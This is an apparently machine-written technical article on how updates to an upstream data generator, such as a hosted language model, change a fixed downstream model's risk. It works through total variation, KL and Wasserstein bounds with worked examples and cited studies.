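# How a changing data generator shifts a downstream model's risk, and when the model must be retrained

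## What changes for a model when the source of its data changes?

Most theory about machine-learning models assumes that the data a model receives in use follow the same probability distribution as the examples it was trained on. When the two distributions differ, researchers call the difference *distribution shift*. Some shifts come from the outside world, as when winter brings a wave of pneumonia to a clinic. Others come from inside the computing system, because many models take their data from another component that engineers keep updating. For example, a car's pedestrian detector may use the output of a depth-estimation model, and a toxicity filter may use the numbers that a language model computes from a text.

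The *generator* is the component whose outputs supply the data. The *learner* is the downstream model that learns from those outputs or has to perform on them. Neither term implies a particular technology. For example, the generator could be an image generator, a recommender that determines which films people rate, or an earlier version of the learner. A *fixed learner* keeps its parameters while the generator changes.

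Engineers ran into this problem long before they built on language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) called it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a change in the distribution of one input can alter how a model uses all the others. Hosted language models have made the problem harder to notice because providers change the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an address that stays the same (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026, *Test Before You Deploy*). In the best-known case, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time* (Chen et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Both models also made more formatting mistakes in code, and the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to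 10%. A downstream program that ran the code exactly as it arrived could therefore fail even though nobody had changed the program.

Chishti and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. One database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed a check for safe encoding the next day. They suspect an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but there were few runs and the answers varied between them anyway, so chance explains the failure about as well.

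### Risk and risk drift

To say how much a change of generator matters, one needs a number for how well the learner does. A *loss* function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores the output of learner $f$ on input $x$ against the true answer $y$. In classification the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* is the expected loss under a stated distribution:

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

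Here $P_t$ is the distribution of inputs and true answers that version $t$ of the generator gives rise to. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a deployed model whose data change over time. We can't observe the risk directly, so we estimate it by averaging the loss over a sample with known answers. This works without further assumptions only if the loss has an upper limit. Otherwise, a very rare and very large loss could dominate the true average but never appear in the sample.

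*Risk drift* is the change in a fixed learner's risk, $R_t(f) - R_0(f)$. It can be positive or negative, and it can stay near zero even when the distribution shifts a lot. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates this with points spread evenly over a square, where the label depends on which side of a circular arc a point lies, apart from a little noise. The shift crowds the points towards one corner. A model that has learned the arc still separates the classes well, although a statistical test could detect the change in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore want an alarm only when the risk has risen by more than a tolerance set in advance, and they count shifts that lower the risk as benign.

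A small example shows how drift arises. Suppose a language model writes replies of three kinds: short answers, summaries and code. A fixed checker labels each reply as correct or incorrect. It mislabels 2% of the short answers, 10% of the summaries and 40% of the code. Then the provider updates the language model, which now writes more code and fewer short answers. Within each kind, the replies are just like the old ones.

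| Kind of reply | Checker's error rate | Share before | Contribution to risk before | Share after | Contribution to risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Summaries | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| Code | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| All replies | | 1.0 | 0.082 | 1.0 | 0.158 |

The risk rises from 0.082 to 0.158, so the drift is 0.076. A fifth of all replies moved from short answers, where the error rate is 0.02, to code, where it is 0.40. Multiplying that fraction by the difference in error rates gives the same drift: 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.076. The total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, which here is 0.2.

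The checker's overall error rate has nearly doubled, although its error rate on each of its three jobs is unchanged. An engineer who tested each job separately might conclude that nothing had happened. Chishti and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, since an overall score can hold steady while performance on one category gets much worse. To catch both problems, an engineer has to track each category's error rate and its share of the data.

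If the provider had made the reverse update, from the second mixture to the first, the checker's risk would have fallen by almost half, from 0.158 to 0.082, without any change to the checker.

### The test data, the training data, or both

The checker stayed fixed while its input data changed, but a new generator can also change the data a learner is trained on. Let $f_0$ be the learner fitted to data from the old generator and $f_1$ the learner fitted to data from the new one. This allows three different comparisons, and people call all of them the effect of the update.

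**Only the evaluation distribution moves.** This is the risk drift defined above, $R_1(f_0) - R_0(f_0)$. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tries to imitate it for toxicity filters. The paper fits a simple classifier to embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes from a text, then freezes the classifier and perturbs the embeddings of the test comments. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from at least 85% to about 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence would have given little warning.

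This result may show little about real updates, because the disturbance was artificial. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that actual updates may behave differently. The disturbance may also have been larger than they report. They equate their noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise applies that level to each coordinate separately. Over 896 coordinates, the noise adds up to a vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding, which would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees.

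**Only the training distribution moves.** Here the comparison is $R_0(f_1) - R_0(f_0)$, where the test stays the same and the model differs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies an image tagger whose developers periodically collect new photos from the internet and retrain it, that is, fit its parameters again. People supply some of the new tags, and the previous tagger supplies the rest. The paper always evaluates the retrained tagger against tags made by people. In one of its experiments, the retrained classifiers became both more accurate and more biased, so whether the change in training data did harm depended on which quantity was measured.

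**Both move.** This is the usual situation when a team updates a generator and then retrains whatever depends on it. The total change splits into two parts:

$$R_1(f_1) - R_0(f_0) = \left[R_1(f_0) - R_0(f_0)\right] + \left[R_1(f_1) - R_1(f_0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the risk drift of the old learner, and the second is the change in risk on the new data due to retraining. Suppose retraining lowers the checker's risk on the new mixture from 0.158 to 0.110. It can then be true both that retraining cut the error rate by almost a third and that the system makes more errors than it did before the update.

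A model's evaluation distribution can change even when the test set stays the same. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) consider chains of models in which one model's output is the next one's input. For example, if a pedestrian detector uses depth estimates from another model, replacing the depth model can change the detector's inputs even though the test photographs and their labels are the same.

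### Inputs, label frequencies, and the relation between them

The effect on a model also depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The joint probability of an input and its label factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and each standard kind of shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed. The terminology took time to become standard. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found half a dozen terms for dataset shift in general and contradictory definitions of covariate shift.

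In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, if users start asking a language model to translate more contracts and fewer emails, a program that checks the translations receives a different mix of texts, but how common a type of text is does not affect whether a given translation is faithful.

*Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each label occurs while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier fitted in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in either month, but the same X-ray now implies a higher probability of disease. If 5% were the true rate, Bayes' rule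 would multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 53 for every X-ray, so one that justified a probability of 2% in August would justify about 52% in January. A classifier still calibrated to August's rate will therefore miss doubtful cases, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in their example is above 5%.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a moderation team might widen its definition of abuse to include comments that were acceptable last month. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions an extreme case for a task with two labels, in which the labels' probabilities swap for every input. A classifier with a 5% error rate would then be wrong 95% of the time, and detecting the shift would require fresh labels because it could not be seen from the inputs alone.

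In a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), Amos Storkey calls the kind of change in the three-kinds example mixture component shift. The data come from several sources, and their proportions change while each source stays the same. Storkey thinks the wider family that includes this shift may be the most common form of shift, and gives the example of a product made in several factories whose shares of the supply vary. The three-kinds example is also a covariate shift, because anyone can tell code from a summary by looking at it, so the probability that a given reply is correct has not changed.

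Real updates rarely change only one factor. A new language model may write more code, write it in a different style and get it right more often. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded simultaneous changes in both factors as impossible to solve. It can even be hard to say what has changed. If a new image generator produces pictures unlike anything the old one made, the old distribution has no definite $P(y \mid x)$ for them, so there is nothing to compare the new labels with. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address this by pairing new inputs mostly with nearby old ones, using a plan that keeps the total distance low, and comparing the labels within the pairs. The result is well defined and can be estimated from samples, but it depends on how distance is measured, and there are many defensible choices for pictures or text.

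### Open and closed loops

In the checker example, the provider updated the language model, and the checker did not influence the update. Such a system is an *open loop*, in which the generator affects the learner but the learner does not affect the generator. In a *closed loop*, the learner's outputs also change what the generator later produces. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that evolve over time.

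Retraining creates a feedback loop only when the model's decisions affect its future training data. If new examples arrive regardless of those decisions, Pagan and colleagues still classify the system as open, with a growing memory. By contrast, a lender finds out whether people repay only if it gives them loans, so its model's past decisions select its future training data.

Taori and Hashimoto's image tagger is another closed loop, and it can amplify an imbalance in its data. Suppose two thirds of the existing tags on photographs of health workers are "nurse", and the photographs do not reveal whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. The tagger that makes the fewest errors tags every new photograph "nurse". Once there are as many machine-tagged photographs as old ones, 83% of the tags are "nurse" instead of 67%. A tagger that picked "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would make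 more errors but keep the proportion at 67%.

Language models can be part of such loops too. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), models are increasingly trained on their own filtered outputs. Training on earlier models' outputs can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or diversity.

In an open loop, $P_1$ does not depend on the learner in use, so one can compare any number of candidate learners on a sample from it. In a closed loop, $P_1$ depends on the learner deployed at time 0, so a candidate that does well on today's sample might do badly on the data that would follow from its own deployment. The theory of performative prediction covers this problem. Feedback does not always make things worse. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated how much one group of users liked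 an item, and the clicks on its own recommendations corrected the error over time.

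## How far can a fixed model's risk move for a given total variation distance?

In the checker example, a fifth of the replies moved from one kind to another and the checker's risk rose by 0.076. An engineer who knows only that a fifth of the probability has moved, and not where it went, can still put a limit on the rise. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. It also equals half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

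$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \sup_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p_1(z) - p_0(z)|$$

Each outcome $z$ is an input together with its true answer, and an integral replaces the sum for continuous data. The two expressions agree because the largest difference occurs for the event that contains every outcome $P_1$ makes more likely. Both distributions add up to 1, so the other outcomes lose as much probability as this event gains, and the absolute changes add up to twice that gain. In the checker example, the three shares change by −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The absolute changes add up to 0.4, so the TV is 0.2, and the event with the largest difference is "the reply is code".

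Papers differ on whether total variation distance includes a factor of one half. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines "variation divergence" as twice the supremum, over all events, of the difference in probability, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) also uses the full L1 distance. Combining a formula from one paper with a distance from another can therefore make the result wrong by a factor of two.

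### The bound and its proof

If the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, then for any fixed learner $f$

$$|R_1(f) - R_0(f)| \le M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, prove this by cutting the loss into events. Write $g(z)$ for the learner's loss on outcome $z$. A number between 0 and $M$ equals the total length of the thresholds $t$ that lie below it, so

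$$g(z) = \int_0^M \mathbf{1}\{g(z) > t\}\,dt$$

Taking the expectation of both sides turns each indicator into a probability, and the risk under either distribution becomes $R_i(f) = \int_0^M P_i(g > t)\,dt$. Subtracting one risk from the other gives

$$R_1(f) - R_0(f) = \int_0^M \left[P_1(g > t) - P_0(g > t)\right]dt$$

For each $t$, "the loss exceeds $t$" is an event, so the bracket is at most the total variation distance in absolute value. Integrating from 0 to $M$ gives the bound. The bound holds regardless of how the model was trained or which factor of the distribution changed.

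The risk rises by the full $M \cdot \mathrm{TV}$ when the learner has the maximum loss on everything that became more likely and zero loss on everything that became less likely. To reach this limit, the checker would have to mislabel every piece of code and label every short answer correctly. With its 10% error rate on summaries, its risk would go from 0.13 to 0.33, a rise of exactly 0.2. So the bound would not hold for every learner if $M$ were replaced by a smaller constant.

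Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, state the bound with the full L1 distance in place of the total variation distance. Their version is correct but twice as loose as necessary, and would allow the checker's risk to rise by 0.4.

The real checker is much better than the worst case, so we can use its error rates to tighten the bound. The replies within each kind have not changed, so we can first average the loss within each kind. The risk is then a weighted average of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Subtracting 0.02 from all three lowers both risks equally and leaves the drift unchanged, so we can replace $M$ with the spread, 0.38. The bound becomes 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076, which equals the observed drift because all the probability that moved went from the kind with the lowest error rate to the kind with the highest. If the same fifth had moved from short answers to summaries,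 the drift would have been only 0.016, but the bound would have been the same.

This refinement depends on knowing that only the mixture has changed. Suppose the new language model also writes code that is harder to check, and the error rate on code rises to 0.60. The drift is then 0.136, well above 0.076. The original bound still holds, but the TV is now larger than the change in the shares because the distribution within code has changed too.

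### Several updates, and data from several sources

TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version of a generator to the last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbouring versions. Over $T$ updates,

$$|R_T(f) - R_0(f)| \le M \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{TV}(P_{t-1}, P_t)$$

Ten updates with a TV of 0.03 each could therefore raise an error rate by up to 0.3, even if each looked harmless on its own. The sum of the distances can also greatly overstate the change in risk. If a second update to the language model restored the original mixture of replies, the two distances would add up to 0.4, but the checker's risk would return to its original value. Measuring each new version's distance from the version used to fit the learner avoids this problem.

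Often the generator supplies only part of the data. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ comes from the generator and the rest from a source that stays the same. The unchanged part cancels when we subtract the old data distribution from the new one, so the TV distance between them is exactly $\lambda$ times the TV distance between the old and new generators. For example, if a chatbot writes 30% of the messages that a moderation filter receives, and its replacement writes the same share, the switch can't change the filter's error rate by more than 0.3, however different the new chatbot is.

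Mixing matters for training data as well. Kua and Song consider a training set with $\alpha$ generated images for every real one. The classifier with the lowest risk on this mixture need not be the best one for real images, but its risk on real images is above the minimum by at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, G)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real images and $G$ that of generated ones. The fraction $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ is the generated share, and the 2 appears because the proof applies the TV bound to two classifiers, the best one for the mixture and the best one for real images.

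### Bounds from the KL divergence

It is often easier to work with the KL divergence than with TV. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so averaging the log ratio of two models' probabilities over texts sampled from the first gives an estimate of their KL divergence. Two inequalities convert it into a bound on TV, and Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, proves and compares them. The better known is Pinsker's:

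$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)}$$

Pinsker's inequality can be proved by recording only whether a given event happens. Discarding the other details can't increase the KL divergence. With two outcomes left, a short calculus argument shows that the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference in the event's probability. The largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance, so the KL divergence is at least twice the squared total variation distance.

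Pinsker's bound reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2, and beyond that it is useless, since TV never exceeds 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality doesn't have this problem:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)}}$$

Its proof sums the smaller of $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ over all outcomes $z$, which gives $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, and then the larger, which gives $1 + \mathrm{TV}$. The product of these sums is $1 - \mathrm{TV}^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least $\left(\sum_z \sqrt{p_0(z)\,p_1(z)}\right)^2$, which is at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ by Jensen's inequality.

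For the checker's data, the KL divergence from the old mixture to the new one is about 0.133. Pinsker's inequality therefore bounds the TV by 0.26 and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds it by 0.35, while the true value is 0.2. The KL divergence is not symmetric. In the other direction it is 0.167, which gives a Pinsker bound of 0.29. Both Pinsker bounds hold, so one can use the smaller.

According to *On f-Divergences*, Pinsker's bound is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber up to a KL divergence of about 1.594, where both bounds are about 0.89. Bretagnolle–Huber is therefore tighter only when neither inequality limits a learner's error rate much. It's more useful in proofs, such as Canonne's derivation of how many tosses it takes to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one with very high confidence.

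### Why long outputs weaken the bound

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two versions of a model can be very close at every step and still give very different distributions over whole replies. A checker judges whole replies, so its risk bound must use the distance between the distributions over whole replies.

Suppose the TV between the two versions' next-token distributions is at most 0.01, whatever the preceding text. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between whole sequences with a *coupling*, which means sampling from both versions together with linked random choices so that the samples agree as often as possible. As long as the two texts are identical, both versions have the same context, and the next tokens differ with probability at most 0.01. After 500 tokens the texts are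 still identical with probability at least $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. An event can only be true of one text and false of the other if the texts differ, so

$$\mathrm{TV} \le 1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, this bound is nearly useless because it passes 0.5 after 69 tokens. To keep it below 0.05 for 500 tokens, the distance per token would have to be at most about 0.0001.

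How close the true distance comes to this limit depends on how the versions differ. Suppose the new version inserts, with probability 0.01 at each step, a symbol that the old version never uses, and is otherwise the same. The probability that the symbol appears somewhere in 500 tokens is 0 under the old version and 0.993 under the new one, so the distance equals the limit. If instead each token is an independent coin toss and the update changes the chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.51, the distance per token is again 0.01, but the TV over 500 tokens is only about 0.18. After 50,000 tosses it reaches about 0.97, because the proportion of heads is then usually enough to identify the coin. *TV-Regulated OPD* (2026) makes the same point about sequences of coin tosses.

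Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, shows that for independent components, the joint TV is at least of the order of the square root of the sum of the squared component TVs, and at most the sum of the component TVs. For 500 components with a TV of 0.01 each, these quantities are 0.22 and 5. He also proves that any estimate based only on the TVs of $n$ components must leave a gap of about $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, so a better formula for combining per-token TVs won't close this gap.

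Knowing the KL divergence of each step can give a tighter bound. KL divergences add up over independent components, and the bound from Pinsker's inequality grows only with the square root of their total. For the two coins, the KL divergence is about 0.0002 per toss, or 0.1 over 500 tosses, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV by 0.22. This is close to the true value of 0.18 and far better than the 0.993 from coupling. For the inserted symbol, Pinsker's inequality gives a value above 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives both kinds of bound for the text that precedes each token, one growing in proportion to the length and the other with its square root.

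Experiments have also found large distances between whole sequences. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to predict simple random sequences. From 128 sampled sequences, it estimated a TV as high as 1.0000 for one pair, and it attributes such values to tiny differences per token that accumulate. A downstream model's risk might still stay the same. If the checker in the example above ignored the inserted symbol, its risk wouldn't change, despite a TV of 0.993.

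### Estimating TV from samples

When both versions' probabilities are available, TV is easy to estimate, even for long texts. One samples texts from the old version, divides each text's probability under the new version by its probability under the old one, and averages how far the ratio falls below 1, counting zero when the ratio is above 1. *TV-Regulated OPD* notes that this estimate is unbiased and bounded. In speculative decoding, which uses a small model to draft text for a larger one, the token acceptance rate also measures the distance directly.

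Engineers often have only the generator's outputs, however. Two samples of photographs almost never share an identical image, so counting how often each image occurs would give a distance of 1 even if both samples came from the same generator. A better estimate requires assumptions about how probability is spread between the observed images, and in high dimensions nearly all of the space contains no samples. Ben-David and colleagues cite proofs that no method can accurately estimate the L1 distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples.

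A classifier can provide a one-sided answer. Mix equal numbers of outputs from the two generators and train a classifier to tell them apart. As Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, explain, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$. A particular classifier can only do worse, so

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - 2 \times \text{error rate}$$

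For example, if a classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the TV is at least 0.4. In practice the error rate is estimated from a sample. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) constructs lower bounds that account for this and hold with a stated probability.

A guarantee about risk needs an upper limit on TV, and a classifier that does no better than chance doesn't provide one. The generators may be nearly identical, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. Tao and colleagues show how quickly their estimate approaches the true distance, but only by assuming a form for the distributions, such as Gaussian. To justify this, they cite earlier evidence that the embeddings of generated images and texts are roughly Gaussian.

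### Distances for a restricted class of models

TV takes the largest difference over all events, including ones that have nothing to do with any mistake the learner could make. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only events on which two models from a chosen class $H$ disagree. For classifiers with two labels, they define

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P_0, P_1) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in H} \left|P_0(h(x) \ne h'(x)) - P_1(h(x) \ne h'(x))\right|$$

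This is never larger than the full L1 distance between the input distributions. Every classifier $h$ in the class then satisfies

$$R_1(h) \le R_0(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P_0, P_1) + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the lowest combined risk, old plus new, that any single model in the class can achieve. The proof compares $h$ with that model. On the new data, the risk of $h$ is at most the other model's risk plus the rate at which the two disagree. The disagreement rate on the new data exceeds the rate on the old data by at most half the divergence, and the old rate is at most the sum of the two models' old risks.

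If the class is not too complex, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence, but the guarantee may require a great many. The toxicity-filter experiment by Sahoo and colleagues used embeddings of 896 numbers. For linear classifiers on embeddings of that size, the allowance for sampling error in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 0.65 at 95% confidence, even with a million unlabelled texts from each generator. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the theorem covers every possible pair of distributions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

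Unlabelled data also contain no information about $\lambda$. If the two labels swap for every input, an extreme concept shift, the divergence is zero, but every classifier's old and new risks add up to 1. So $\lambda = 1$, and the bound allows any error rate.

The *discrepancy distance* of Mansour and colleagues extends the idea to other losses. It replaces the rate at which two models disagree with the expected loss between their predictions, so it also works when a model predicts a number. It can be zero for two different distributions, which is reasonable if no model in the class is sensitive to the difference. But it still compares models with one another, not with the true answers.

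Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, use a version with true labels, the *labeled discrepancy*. It is simply the largest rise in risk among all the models in the class:

$$\mathrm{dis}(P_1, P_0) = \sup_{h \in H} \left[R_1(h) - R_0(h)\right]$$

If the class contains only the deployed learner, this is the risk drift itself. Adding models can only raise it, up to at most $M$ times the TV distance. An engineer who has fresh labels and cares about one fixed learner can measure its drift directly, without using the theory. A larger class is useful when the learner might change, because the result then covers every model that retraining could choose from that class.

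### Lower bounds measured on image generators

Since no classifier's error rate can change by more than the TV, any measured change is a lower bound on the TV. Kua and Song used this to find lower bounds for four image generators on six datasets. The generators were a variational autoencoder (VAE), two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE), which turn noise into images step by step, and a flow-matching model, which moves noise to images along a learned path. For each generator and dataset, they used 36 classifiers, covering four architectures and nine ratios of generated to real training images, from 0 to 8. They tested each classifier on real images and on about 5,000 newly generated ones, and kept the largest difference in error rate.

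| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

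Where the value is 0.70 or 0.77, replacing real photographs with the VAE's blurry ones changed at least one classifier's error rate by 70 percentage points or more. The small values are harder to interpret. On MNIST, the VAE has a smaller value than either diffusion model, but its images differ more from the real ones by the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality (20.9, against 5.0 and 8.0). These classifiers may be insensitive to the flaws in the VAE's digits.

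The skin-lesion data show how far such a lower bound can fall short. One diagnosis makes up 67% of the real images but only 14% of the generated ones, because Kua and Song generated equal numbers for all seven diagnoses. This difference alone puts the TV above 0.5, yet the classifiers' gaps were between 0.21 and 0.40. If a classifier is about equally accurate on all diagnoses, changing their frequencies barely changes its overall accuracy, however large the TV.

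The gaps grew when the generators were trained on less data. With a fifth of the real training images, DDPM's lower bound rose from 0.13 to 0.72 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.50 on CIFAR-100. Those generators also received fewer training updates, so the shortage of data may not be the only cause.

In the experiments, mixing generated images into the training data did far less damage than the bound allows. With one VAE image for every real one on CIFAR-10, the TV term in the bound is at least 0.77, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by 77 percentage points or more. The accuracy of ResNet-18, the best of the four architectures, fell from 94.85% to 93.38%, and the accuracy of the other three changed by less than a tenth of a point.

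## When does the Wasserstein distance give a more useful bound?

Suppose a new image generator makes every picture slightly brighter than the old one, and no new picture is identical to an old one. The total variation (TV) distance is then 1, so the TV bound allows any change in a learner's error rate, even though most learners would treat the new pictures almost exactly like the old ones. TV depends on how much probability moves but not how far, while the *Wasserstein-1 distance* (W1) depends on both.

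### Definition and bound

W1 requires a distance $d(z, z')$ between individual outcomes. A *transport plan* turns the old distribution into the new one by specifying how much probability to move from each outcome $z$ to each outcome $z'$. Mathematically, it is a coupling $\gamma$ of $P_0$ and $P_1$, the same tool that gave the bound for long texts. W1 is the average distance under the best plan:

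$$W_1(P_0, P_1) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\left[d(z, z')\right]$$

Panaretos and Zemel (2018) point out in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* that any coupling gives an upper bound on W1. For the brighter pictures, one can pair each old picture with its brightened copy, and W1 is at most the average distance within these pairs. TV has a matching formula, which Gibbs and Su (2002) include in their survey, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. It is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that $z$ and $z'$ differ, so a short move counts as much as a long one.

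A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $|g(z) - g(z')| \le L\, d(z, z')$ for every pair of outcomes. Suppose the learner's loss, as a function of the outcome, has this property. The proof of the risk bound then takes three lines, as in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025). Under any transport plan, $z$ follows the old distribution and $z'$ the new one, so

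$$|R_1(f) - R_0(f)| = \left|\mathbb{E}_\gamma[g(z') - g(z)]\right| \le \mathbb{E}_\gamma|g(z') - g(z)| \le L\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(z, z')]$$

This holds for every plan, and therefore also for the best one:

$$|R_1(f) - R_0(f)| \le L \cdot W_1(P_0, P_1)$$

Unlike the TV bound, this one does not require the loss to have an upper limit.

*Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality* is a second way to define W1:

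$$W_1(P_0, P_1) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(g) \le 1} \left(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g]\right)$$

The proof above shows that the right-hand side can't exceed W1, and the duality theorem adds that the two sides are equal. So the average of some function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by $L \cdot W_1$, or arbitrarily close to it, and no smaller multiple of W1 would bound the change for every such function. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses duality as the basis of a training method. One network, the critic, searches for the function $g$ whose average differs most between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce that difference.

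### Three comparisons with total variation

In the following cases, each data point is a single number, the distance between two points is their absolute difference, and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

| Change in the data | TV | W1 | Informative bound if $L = 1$ | W1 bound is tighter if $L$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves from 0 to 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | W1 only | 100 |
| 1% moves from 0 to 1,000, the rest stays at 0 | 0.01 | 10 | TV only | 0.001 |
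| A Gaussian with variance 1 moves its mean from 0 to 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | Both, but TV is tighter | 0.4 |

In the first case, the probability that the number is 0 falls from 1 to 0, so the TV distance is 1. The only transport plan moves all the mass by 0.01, so W1 is 0.01. Arjovsky and colleagues give a version with two parallel lines, where the TV distance is 1 unless the lines coincide, while W1 always equals the gap between them.

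In the second case, the reverse of the first, only 0.01 of the probability moves, but it moves 1,000 units, so W1 is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Gibbs and Su cite a similar example in which a fraction $1/n$ of the probability moves $n$ units. As $n$ grows, the TV goes to zero but W1 stays at 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the TV bound doesn't apply, and W1 is the right distance to use here. Suppose the learner always predicts 0, the true answer is the number itself, and the loss is the absolute error. The risk then rises from 0 to 10, the most the W1 bound allows.

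The two Gaussians differ most in the probability they give to the event "the number is above 0.05", where 0.05 is halfway between their means. That probability rises from 48% to 52%. In one dimension, W1 is the average difference between corresponding quantiles, so it is 0.1 here because every quantile rises by 0.1.

Gibbs and Su also prove that W1 is at most $D \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two outcomes. A loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ can vary by at most $LD$, so if nothing else limits the loss, the W1 bound is never worse than the TV bound. The TV bound is better in the second case because the loss can't exceed 1, while $LD$ is 1,000.

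W1 can also help with long texts. The earlier language model that inserts an unused symbol with probability 0.01 at each step has a TV of 0.993 over 500 tokens. It inserts only about five symbols, so W1 is about 5 if distance is the number of tokens added or removed. If each of those tokens changed a checker's loss by at most 0.001, the drift would be at most about 0.005. Few real checkers meet this condition, though, because adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong.

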